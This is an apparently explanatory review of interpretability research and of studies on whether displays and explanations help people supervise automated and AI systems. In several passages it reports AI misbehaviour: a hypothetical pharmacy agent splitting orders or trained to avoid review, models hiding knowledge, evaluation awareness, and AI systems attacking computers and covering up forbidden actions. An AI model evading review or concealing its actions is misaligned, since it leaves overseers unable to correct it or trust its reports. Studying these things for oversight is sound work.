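Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, are the obvious parts to study. Early researchers found that many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing each concept as a combination of several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 guide for general readers, gives an example with three neurons, where 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

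A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. Engineers train it to rebuild each activation as a sum of as few dictionary entries as possible. In the three-neuron example the entries are cat (1, 1, 0), chair (1, 0, 1) and bread (0, 1, 1). An activation of (3, 2, 1) is then two parts cat and one part chair. In a common version, training reduces this quantity:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Here x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version, each f is the amount of one dictionary entry, and λ sets the penalty for using entries. Real dictionaries have far more entries than the layer has neurons, so many sums could rebuild the same activation. The penalty favours sums with few entries. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), and Anthropic later applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

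A dictionary lists the parts, and an attribution graph shows how they affect one another on one input. Each arrow has a number showing how much one entry's activity added to another's. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an entry labelled "keep the amount down" has a strength of 8 when the pharmacy agent places its second £4,800 order. The graph might show that 5 of this came from an entry for the £5,000 approval limit, 1 from an entry for the supplier's terms, and 2 from entries that nobody has managed to label. The developer would conclude that the agent was mostly responding to the approval limit. Anthropic researchers described the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tries it on a mechanism researchers already understood.

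A small study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives an idea of what a finished explanation looks like. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers multiple-choice questions incorrectly when the user seems to intend harm. They wrote 129 two-option questions, and Haiku got all of them right. When they added a statement that the user would do something harmful with the answer, Haiku got 48.1 per cent right, about the same as guessing.

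The explanation concerns attention heads, which determine which earlier parts of a text the model draws on. A head compares a pattern at the current position, called the query, with a pattern at each earlier position, called the key, and draws most on the positions that match best. Using a dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder's, the researchers found entries for detecting harm in the keys and entries for refusal in the queries. When the two combine, the score of the correct option falls, so the heads draw less on it. Turning down a single refusal entry restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

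The mechanism suggests that signs of harm disrupt the step in which Haiku finds the right option. Someone who saw only the answers might make the broader claim that Haiku withholds information from people who mean harm. Knowing the mechanism, a developer could check whether the same disruption occurs when a nurse asks about a fatal dose in order to avoid it. But the repair left about nine of the 129 questions wrong, and Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting.

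### From the diagram to the overseer

An explanation of this kind is hard for an overseer to use because it covers one model's answers to one format of question, in terms of keys, queries and dictionary entries. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, gives the example of a general practitioner who uses an AI system to help with a diagnosis. It notes that not every dictionary entry corresponds to something people can interpret or act on, and gives this as a possible reason to let people question and edit models in ordinary language.

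The labels can also be inaccurate. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model reported different results. An entry that researchers labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even to text with no logical connection to religion. A label is a short description of something complicated, so it can be wrong in the same way as a description of the whole model.

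Somebody therefore has to condense the graph into a sentence or two before the pharmacist can act on it. People who want the mechanism first can accept this, but they want whoever writes the short description to know what it leaves out.

### Testing the argument

A high-level description is much shorter than the system it describes, so it has to leave some cases out. Proponents of explaining the mechanism first argue that only someone who knows the mechanism can say which cases are missing, and that an overseer who does not know which are missing cannot rely on the description.

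A short description of a simple system can be complete. "Order 300 more vials when fewer than 200 remain" leaves nothing out if a programmer wrote exactly that rule. Rudin's reasoning allows for this case, and she would advise using the short rule and discarding the complicated model. Nobody has found a short equivalent for a large language model, so in practice descriptions do lose something for the systems that worry overseers most.

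Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured how much a short description of a single neuron leaves out, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activity with what the descriptions predicted, token by token. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair, which is impressive for a sentence or two but leaves about a quarter of that damage unrepaired. One neuron responds to Colorado but also has a rare second role connected with tornadoes, which the label "Colorado" would leave out.

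Mechanistic accounts therefore drop cases as well. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activity, and the model's average error at predicting text rose by only 2.9 per cent. This makes the network much simpler to study, but an average reveals little about rare events. If the pharmacy agent places one dangerous order in 10,000, a simplified version of the model could lose that behaviour without any visible change in the average error.

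The claim that only the mechanism reveals the missing cases is the weakest part of the argument, though good evidence supports a milder version. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined open models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. These models score worse on a test of that knowledge, so a behavioural summary might report that they no longer have it. An analysis of the neurons indicated that most of the training methods hide the knowledge rather than remove it. An overseer with only the test scores might approve the release of a model whose hazardous knowledge someone could recover.

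But other methods can find missing cases too. Someone who suspects that the model relies on the anglers' fingers can test it on photographs without hands, and a large enough sample of conversations may include a rare case. Knowing only part of the mechanism also isn't enough to prove that a list of exceptions is complete. Goel and colleagues know why Haiku fails on most of their questions, but not why it still fails on the last nine.

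Mechanistic tools can also produce explanations of things that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it tested many points without correcting for chance. A neural network with random parameters provides a similar test, since it has learned nothing. The paper reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that intervene on a network can yield plausible explanations of random networks. It recommends treating an explanation as an estimate, stating its uncertainty, and comparing it with specific alternatives. An overseer should apply this advice to both verbalizers and circuit diagrams.

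The argument supports looking at mechanisms when a missed case would be serious, but it doesn't show that overseers need a full explanation before using a description for any purpose.

### The pragmatic turn

Some of the programme's leading researchers have decided not to wait. Neel Nanda was the lead author of the modular addition study and a co-author of *Open Problems*. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. The team now tries to solve problems that directly affect whether advanced AI goes well, and to measure its progress by experiment.

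It does this with proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for a safety problem that nobody can yet test directly. For the pharmacy, a proxy task might be to find out which of 20 agents had secretly been trained to avoid review. Nanda and colleagues advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, steering it, training a probe or reading its written reasoning, and trying something more complex only when these fail. They still allow work driven by curiosity, but only for a fixed period and with a proxy task to check the result.

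In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had been influenced by Anthropic's investigation of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering did better than more complex methods. He has also become more pessimistic about the original goal. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him on the podcast *80,000 Hours*, reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking.

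Anthropic's interpretability team has also turned towards nearer-term safety work. Lindsey's reasons come from recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted and explain the cause to the public, and they cannot wait for a complete theory of neural networks.

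Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of the monitors for its deployed models, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is a cautious use, because a monitor that catches some problems is worth having when other safeguards back it up, even if nobody understands every step of how it works. It would be a poor sole basis for deciding to release a model.

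The turn has not ended work on the older tools. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

### Researchers who disagree with the turn

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends full understanding as the goal. The essay reports steady progress towards simpler and more rigorously faithful circuits, and argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really happening. In the pharmacy example, a proxy task can distinguish a supplier's cap from an attempt to avoid review only if somebody has thought to build it.

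*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that pragmatists compare studying a model's internals with testing it from outside on the same tasks, even though studying internals takes more effort. The paper argues that this favors work that beats the baseline over work that produces understanding. It also faults NLAs because nobody can trace their explanations and the verbalizer may confabulate. The warning about incentives is fair, but a method that loses to an easier one on every measurable task needs some other evidence that it produces understanding.

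The most optimistic dissent came in October 2026, in Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped develop the idea of superposition but now thinks the evidence for it was misread. He argues that the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape that both share. In his account, many neurons that seem mixed began with one idea and spread to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of a model's neurons by its most generous measure. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if each neuron's positive and negative responses are counted separately, and that 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

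If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network without first training a sparse autoencoder, and every neuron they explain makes its neighbours easier to explain. A full mechanistic account would then be much closer than Nanda thinks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work an important advance but cautions that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. Cammarata himself notes that the figure depends on how much weight researchers give to weak responses and on what they count as one job.

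Knowing what each neuron does is also not enough to predict what the model will do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field began as an attempt to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Predicting a neuron's activity well on ordinary text does not show that a description can do this. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they did help an auditor find hidden behaviours.

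### What would change each side's mind

Nanda and colleagues' rule about simple methods implies that they should return to reverse engineering if it repeatedly succeeds, with reasonable effort, on proxy tasks where simpler methods have failed. Suppose researchers secretly train 20 of 40 pharmacy agents to place a dangerous order under a condition that never occurs in the existing records. Two teams of auditors get the same time and computing power. One uses prompting, probes and verbalizers, and the other may also trace mechanisms. If the first team finds five of the 20 faulty agents and the second finds 15, with no more false alarms among the sound ones, the pragmatists would have a strong reason to change course. They would also have a reason if, as Cammarata predicted, explaining a new behaviour took steadily less work as researchers mapped more of a model.

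To be persuaded that descriptions are enough, the mechanism-first camp would have to see them hold up on inputs unlike those that produced them. Sharkey and colleagues judge understanding by whether people can predict or control a network. The mechanism would add little to oversight if overseers with only a high-level description predicted behavior on such inputs as well as overseers who also had the mechanism, and if this held for larger models and for models trained to hide something. In the pharmacy experiment, both teams would then find about the same number of faulty agents. Rudin's followers would have to see an opaque model clearly beat the best interpretable model that skilled people could build, on a high-stakes decision using ordinary tabular data.

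Planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident in training, so one such experiment would not be enough to convince a careful sceptic on either side. Developers could add evidence from real use. Before each release, they could store a high-level description of the model and whatever they know of its mechanisms. If the model later misbehaved unexpectedly, investigators could check which of the two, if either, contained signs of the problem.

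## Does telling operators more about a system improve their supervision?

The chief pharmacist could ask the supplier for a screen that shows what her agent is ordering, why, and what it expects to happen next. Human factors researchers would expect this to make her a better supervisor, and their experiments suggest that she would decide faster and accept good orders more readily. The experiments provide much weaker evidence that she would stop more bad orders.

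### What the reviews found

In 2022 van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 controlled experiments on displays for safety-critical work, such as choosing which drone to send on a mission. Each experiment compared displays that gave operators more or less information about the automation. Only five experiments measured situation awareness, mental workload and performance together. Most recruited students or members of the public, and they had between 10 and 176 participants each.

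The benefit of extra information depended on the operator's job:

| Operator's job | Situation awareness | Mental workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the automation's proposals | One study, mixed result | No change | Usually better decisions |
| Supervising and stepping in | Same or better | Usually lower | Usually better |
| Only watching | Mixed | Mixed | Rarely measured |

Among the studies of proposals, three found that better-informed people accepted more of the right proposals and rejected more of the wrong ones, and a fourth found no difference. Van de Merwe and co-authors could compare the direction of the results but not combine their sizes, because some studies reported hardly any statistics.

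Earlier reviewers were less encouraged. Two reviews from before 2022 each covered five experiments, two of which appeared in both. The reviewers in one concluded that more information did not consistently improve performance, and those in the other found the evidence for the main models of transparency incomplete or inconclusive. In 2020, Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of the SAT model. Performance sometimes improved as the model predicted and sometimes did not, and they thought it premature to call the model validated.

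Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, also reach different conclusions. Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) found a large benefit to accuracy and a medium benefit to speed, according to Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) in *Transparent systems, opaque results*. They also found that people depended more on the automation when they knew more about it.

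### Why the reviews disagree

Rajabiyazdi's result does not rule out an effect of transparency. When ten studies give scattered results, the margin of error around their average can include zero even if some displays help a lot.

The studies also tested different things as "transparency". Sargent, Walters and Wickens counted raw data, confidence ratings and instructions about an aid's algorithm as forms of transparency. Skraaning and colleagues found differences even among SAT-based displays from the laboratory that invented the SAT model. An average over these studies therefore gives little information about any one display.

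Reviewers can also reach different conclusions because they measure success differently. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the pharmacy agent proposes 1,000 orders, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. With a plain screen, the pharmacist accepts 792 right orders and 28 wrong ones, so 864 of her decisions are correct. With a detailed screen, she accepts 828 right orders and 35 wrong ones, so 893 are correct. Her accuracy rises from 86.4 to 89.3 per cent, but she also accepts seven more wrong orders.

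Researchers separate the two effects with a pair of measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

H is the share of right orders she accepts, and F is the share of wrong orders she accepts. The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means she is better at telling right orders from wrong ones. A negative c means she leans towards agreeing with the agent.

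With the plain screen, H is 0.88 and F is 0.28, which gives a d′ of 1.76 and a c of −0.30. With the detailed screen, H is 0.92 and F is 0.35, so d′ is 1.79 and c is −0.51. She is hardly any better at telling the orders apart, but she is much more inclined to agree. Her overall accuracy rises, but she also agrees to more wrong orders, so whether the detailed screen appears to help depends on which of these a reviewer measures. Sargent, Walters and Wickens found higher accuracy together with greater dependence, which is consistent with this arithmetic but doesn't prove that their gain in accuracy arose this way.

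### Three experiments with nuclear operators

Skraaning and Jamieson's experiments, which van de Merwe and colleagues include in their review, are valuable because the participants were licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components of a plant. The more informative displays showed the automation's activity beside each component, and further screens gave details of the controllers and programs. Operators who had this information responded faster when something went wrong, noticed more abnormal readings and completed more of their tasks. They also found the work less complex.

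The operators did not rate their situation awareness higher when the displays told them only which equipment had failed. In the second experiment, some operators also heard messages explaining why it had failed, and their ratings rose. This supports including reasons in a description, although self-ratings of awareness may partly reflect confidence.

In the third experiment, an automated agent started up a cold plant by itself, and the operators had to watch it and step in when it was interrupted. Some had extra displays listing the agent's current step, its alerts, its past activity and the actions still to come. These displays did not improve awareness, workload or success at the task. Operators with the displays noticed fewer abnormal readings and checked the plant less often.

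Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the plant and the agent, and that the separate displays drew their attention. In the same way, a pharmacist could end up watching an account of her agent's plans instead of the stock levels. Putting the two side by side might help. But operators in the earlier experiments also had some separate screens and did well, so separate displays cannot be the whole explanation. The type of automation and the displays both changed between experiments, so the results do not show which change mattered.

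### Choosing between two vehicles

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have used the same task in a series of experiments, which makes their results easier to compare. For each mission, the participant picks the better of two uncrewed vehicles to search an area. The choice depends on how quickly each vehicle can get there, how easily others could detect it, and how much fuel it needs. The importance of each factor varies between missions, and hazards on the route change the figures. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one of the vehicles but is sometimes wrong.

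Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, recruited 193 students and local residents for 120 missions each. The Recommender used accurate information on 65 per cent of missions for half of the participants and on 90 per cent for the rest. For example, a storm might add 14 minutes to a vehicle's journey when the Recommender added only 10. A medium-detail display showed the Recommender's final journey time, so a participant had to redo the sum to find the mistake. A high-detail display also showed the storm symbol and the 10 minutes, so the participant could compare the 10 directly with the 14 on the map.

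The extra detail helped when the proposal was right. In 94 per cent of these cases, participants with the high-detail display both accepted the proposal and correctly judged whether its information was accurate, compared with 88 per cent for the medium-detail group. They took 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision instead of 18, and reported a slightly lower workload. People had tended not to use good advice from the less reliable Recommender, but the high-detail display removed this disadvantage.

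The extra detail made no overall difference when the proposal was wrong. Participants with the 90 per cent Recommender rejected 65 per cent of its wrong proposals with the high-detail display and 67 per cent with the medium-detail one. They followed about a third of the wrong proposals, even when the evidence of the mistake was on the screen. Participants with the high-detail display and the less reliable Recommender rejected 76 per cent.

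In a later experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students used a Recommender that proposed the right vehicle 75 per cent of the time. They accepted more of the right proposals with a high-detail display than with a low-detail one, which showed little more than the importance of each factor. Their d′, a measure of how well they told right proposals from wrong ones, also rose, so they were not simply agreeing more often. But they rejected no more of the wrong proposals and became more inclined to agree.

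*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the group's experiments. Extra information made operators better at telling right proposals from wrong ones (measured by d′) and faster, reduced their workload and increased their trust. Accuracy rose because operators accepted more of the right proposals, but they did not get significantly better at rejecting wrong ones.

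These experiments could easily miss a modest change in how people treat wrong advice. In Tatasciore and colleagues' two 2025 experiments, each participant saw only about ten wrong proposals with each kind of display. The participants were also novices doing a single simple task. Even so, an overseer who mainly wants to catch rare mistakes should not assume that a more detailed display will help.

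### Agreeing with a system that is wrong

One explanation for this over-reliance is that paying attention takes effort, so people look at information when they expect it to be useful. If the Recommender is nearly always right, checking it rarely helps. A detailed display makes checking easier, but it may also make the advice look better supported, much as the pictures described in Lee and See's review made pilots more willing to follow advice. Gegoff and colleagues could not tell whether their participants ignored the extra detail or looked at it without understanding it, and they suggest tracking eye movements to find out.

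Agreeing with a system more often is an improvement when people trust it too little. In an earlier experiment on avoiding collisions between ships, students followed an aid's advice 71 per cent of the time, although it was right 87 per cent of the time. Pharmer and colleagues then told a new group of 72 students which factors the aid considered, including the rules that ships follow when they meet. This group followed the advice more often and steered more safely. But the aid's formula had also been changed to include those rules, so the new formula may account for part of the improvement.

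Researchers have tried several ways to make people more critical of wrong advice. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, half the students saw a label on each proposal saying whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students rejected more wrong proposals when the Recommender was somewhat confident, but also more right ones, and the labels brought no overall benefit. Pharmer and colleagues found no benefit from confidence figures either.

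Reminders did not work any better. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), whenever participants' trust was out of line with the aid's performance, the computer told them to take their time and check the display carefully, but their accuracy did not improve.

Tatasciore and colleagues let people decide when they wanted more detail, hoping they would study it more closely if they had asked for it. In two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, participants asked for the detail on 39 and 43 per cent of missions. In the first experiment, they asked more often when a mission looked hard. About a fifth of the students never asked. Having the choice did not make people better at telling right proposals from wrong ones. In an earlier experiment, people checked more and rejected more wrong advice when mistakes on some missions cost them more money, but Tatasciore and colleagues used the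 same method and saw no effect.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students different amounts of information and had each student do half of the missions with a recommendation and half without. Without a recommendation, students were better at spotting inaccurate information, but they chose the right vehicle less often and took longer. The pharmacist's agent could therefore withhold its recommendation for controlled drugs, showing her its stock forecast and letting her work out the quantity, while still recommending quantities for routine orders.

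### Army pilots and an extra panel

The US Army report *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) recommends keeping displays opaque by default. The researchers tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on target and managing fuel. When a model estimated that the aviator's workload was too high, the computer could take over a task.

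In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the aviators the estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act. In the other half, they saw only the switches for the automation. The researchers also varied whether the computer took over a task by itself or suggested a handover for the aviator to approve.

The averages that Vogl and colleagues report do not fit their conclusion that the panel increased workload and worsened multitasking, monitoring and the ability to predict what would happen next. On a scale from 0 to 1, the aviators' prediction scores were 0.72 and 0.54 with the panel, and 0.21 and 0.36 without it. Vogl and colleagues reversed the sign of the multitasking and monitoring scores so that higher values would mean more workload, and read that way, the averages for both tasks are also better with the panel. The aviators rated their own workload at about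 61 out of 100 both with and without the panel.

The averages do agree with the summary that comprehension was lower with the panel, especially when the computer took over tasks without the aviators' approval. Even so, unless the published averages contain an error, the case for opaque displays is much weaker than the summary implies. The evidence for letting people approve handovers is better. Comprehension scores were 0.85 without the panel and 0.82 with it when the aviators had a choice, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 when they did not.

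### From scripted aids to learned systems

None of these experiments tested how people supervise a learned system. In the vehicle, ship and aviation studies, the researchers wrote the aid's rules themselves. Hase and Bansal's participants did work with learned models, but they predicted the models' outputs and did not have to decide whether to accept them. Applying the results of the operator experiments to the supervision of neural networks is therefore an extrapolation.

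The best argument for extrapolating these results to opaque AI systems is that the overseer is still a person, who checks a system less when it has a good record, as in Endsley's automation conundrum. The results on over-reliance are therefore the most likely to carry over.

The benefits of transparency are less certain to carry over to verbalizers of neural networks, because they depended on displays that described the aid truthfully. When the Recommender overlooked a hazard, the high-detail display left out the hazard's symbol. The display's figures could be wrong about the mission, but they always matched what the Recommender had calculated. A verbalizer may confabulate. If it explains an agent's bad order with a good reason that played no part in the decision, a pharmacist who checks that reason will find nothing wrong.

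The participants also knew from their instructions what kinds of mistake to look for: the Recommender could overlook a hazard or miscalculate its effect. They only had to choose between two vehicles. No designer can give a comparable list of mistakes for the pharmacy agent, which might order a discontinued drug, misread a supplier's email or split an order to avoid review. A learned system may also reach its answers in an unfamiliar way, like the network that added numbers by rotation. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite research suggesting that people respond faster to a system's proposals, and accept more of them, when it processes information much as they do. A description that made an unfamiliar process sound human might therefore lead operators to accept more proposals than they should.

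Researchers could test much of this with the existing vehicle task. They could replace the Recommender with a trained network and the display with a written description from an activation verbalizer, then compare people who see the description with people who don't. If those who saw it rejected more of the network's wrong proposals, including those with a false explanation, the case for transfer would be much stronger.

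Frequent updates may also keep operators from getting enough practice with a display. In both of the 2025 experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, the high-detail display made no difference to accuracy in the first block of missions. It helped people accept right advice only in the last block, after they had completed 50 to 100 missions with feedback on every decision. This finding is tentative because it comes from comparisons between smaller groups. A pharmacist who reviews 20 orders a day would need up to a week to get that much practice, and she seldom learns straight away whether an order was right. If the supplier changes the agent's behaviour every week, she may never become good at using the display.

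## Can people predict a system better once it has been described to them?

Machine-learning researchers have mostly tested descriptions by forward prediction, in which someone reads a description of a model and then predicts its output on new cases. Most descriptions have improved people's predictions by only a few percentage points. Descriptions tend to help more when a language model makes the predictions, so results from those tests are a poor guide to how much a human overseer would gain.

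### Early tests with people

Doshi-Velez and Kim intended forward prediction as a cheap substitute for testing explanations in real applications. They also proposed counterfactual simulation, in which a person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and has to say what change to the input would produce a different output.

Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another estimated from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, each student studied 16 of a model's decisions and predicted its decisions on new cases, then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted again. Hase and Bansal simplified the companion test by altering the input themselves and asking the students to predict the new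 output.

The students tried five kinds of explanation. The first, LIME, listed the features that counted most and their weights. The second gave a rule that nearly guaranteed the decision, the third showed the most similar known case, and the fourth showed a short series of edits that would reverse the decision. The fifth combined the other four.

In Hase and Bansal's experiment, LIME raised people's prediction accuracy on the personal records by 11 percentage points, and the similar-case method raised it on altered inputs by 9.5 points. No other gain was statistically clear. The margins of error were about ten points either way, so moderate benefits could have gone undetected. The two clear gains are also uncertain, because the experiment made 20 comparisons and about one would look significant by chance.

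The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. The students rated the combined version among the best, but it did not clearly improve their predictions. An overseer who picks a tool because its descriptions feel informative could easily pick the wrong one.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked whether people who can predict a model's output also use the model better. They recruited 3,800 people for four online experiments on apartment prices. In the first, everyone saw the same New York apartments and the same price estimates from a model. Some people saw a model that used two factors, bathrooms and floor area, and others saw one that used eight. Half of each group also saw the model's formula.

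People who saw the two-factor formula predicted the model's estimates best, while those who saw the eight-factor formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no formula. But the people who predicted the model best did not follow its estimates more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, although everyone would have been more accurate on average if they had copied them.

The formula also made people worse at catching a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had overloaded them. In a later experiment, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual essentially eliminated the difference. People who saw the formula also corrected mistakes better when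 they had made their own estimates before they knew about the model. The pharmacy could easily copy both changes by flagging unusual orders and asking the pharmacist for her own figure before showing her the agent's.

### Predicting answers to altered questions

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model's explanation of its answer lets people infer its answers to related questions, a property the paper calls counterfactual simulatability. For example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. The explanation is reasonable about Morocco, but it would mislead a reader into expecting GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too. GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

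Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions for each explanation. People then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Questions with no implied answer dropped out, and the rest gave the explanation's precision:

precision = questions where the implied answer matches the model's answer ÷ questions with an implied answer

Suppose the pharmacy agent explains a large order by writing that it doubled the usual amount because the last delivery came late. The pharmacist considers ten altered versions of the situation. Two involve a price rise, which the explanation does not cover, so they don't count. In the other eight, she expects a double order whenever the last delivery was late and a normal order otherwise. The agent does what she expects in six, so the precision is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

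An explanation could score well on precision by covering only near-copies of the original case. A separate measure, generality, is one minus the average similarity between the questions the explanation covers. If an explanation covers three questions with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its generality is 0.2.

On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77 to 84 per cent. When the researchers forced a model to justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so the measure detects bad explanations. But the measure has no baseline, so it does not show how many of these answers people could have guessed without the explanations.

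Chen and colleagues also had people rate how plausible each explanation was. These ratings barely correlated with precision, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make the explanations better guides to its behaviour.

### Results for newer language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included the missing baseline by having 28 people make predictions first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. They saw a question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted its answer to an altered question. For example, one question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the altered version replaced the car with a sports car. The participants' accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent with the explanation, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

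Explanations that make people much more confident but hardly more accurate could harm oversight. The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also applied to the new question. In other cases, a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. The study was small and its model is now old, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between confidence and accuracy.

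Hong and Roth also used language models as predictors. The explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, which had two possible answers, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 per cent of the time. An explanation that helps a model predict may therefore not help a person as much.

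Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test with only language models as predictors. They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to make and explain judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other models then predicted the judgement on a similar case, usually a real record that differed in one or two details. Mayne and colleagues report the share of possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

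gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a pharmacist's accuracy rises from 62 to 81 per cent, the gain is 19 of a possible 38 percentage points, or 50 per cent. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11 to 37 per cent, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

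Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Gains were lowest on moral dilemmas like this one, at 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for diagnosing diabetes.

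### Predicting from activations

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on three tools that read a model's activations: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. Karvonen had led the development of activation oracles, and so would have welcomed a favourable result.

The researchers first built an automatic procedure for finding odd behaviour and testing its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B was explaining a short program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 replies. When an AI agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it.

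Claude Opus 4.8 then read a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, none of the three tools improved on reading the transcript alone. Each changed the chance that Opus would rate a true claim above a false one by at most about one percentage point. The tools also did not help with claims about a second model, or when GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions.

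The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature that the edit targeted and the behaviour, but it seldom connected them. Among claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

The same kinds of tools had helped auditors study models trained to hide something, such as the Taboo word. Karvonen and colleagues think those tasks are easier because the training leaves a concept in the activations that appears nowhere in the conversation. In the ordinary cases, the cause was already in the prompt, where the predictor could read it. Their result weakens the case for using verbalizers to explain everyday behaviour. It is weaker evidence about hidden causes, because the test covered only behaviours that editing the prompt could explain. Opus 4.8 also reads transcripts far better than most people, and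 nobody has tested whether the tools would help a pharmacist.
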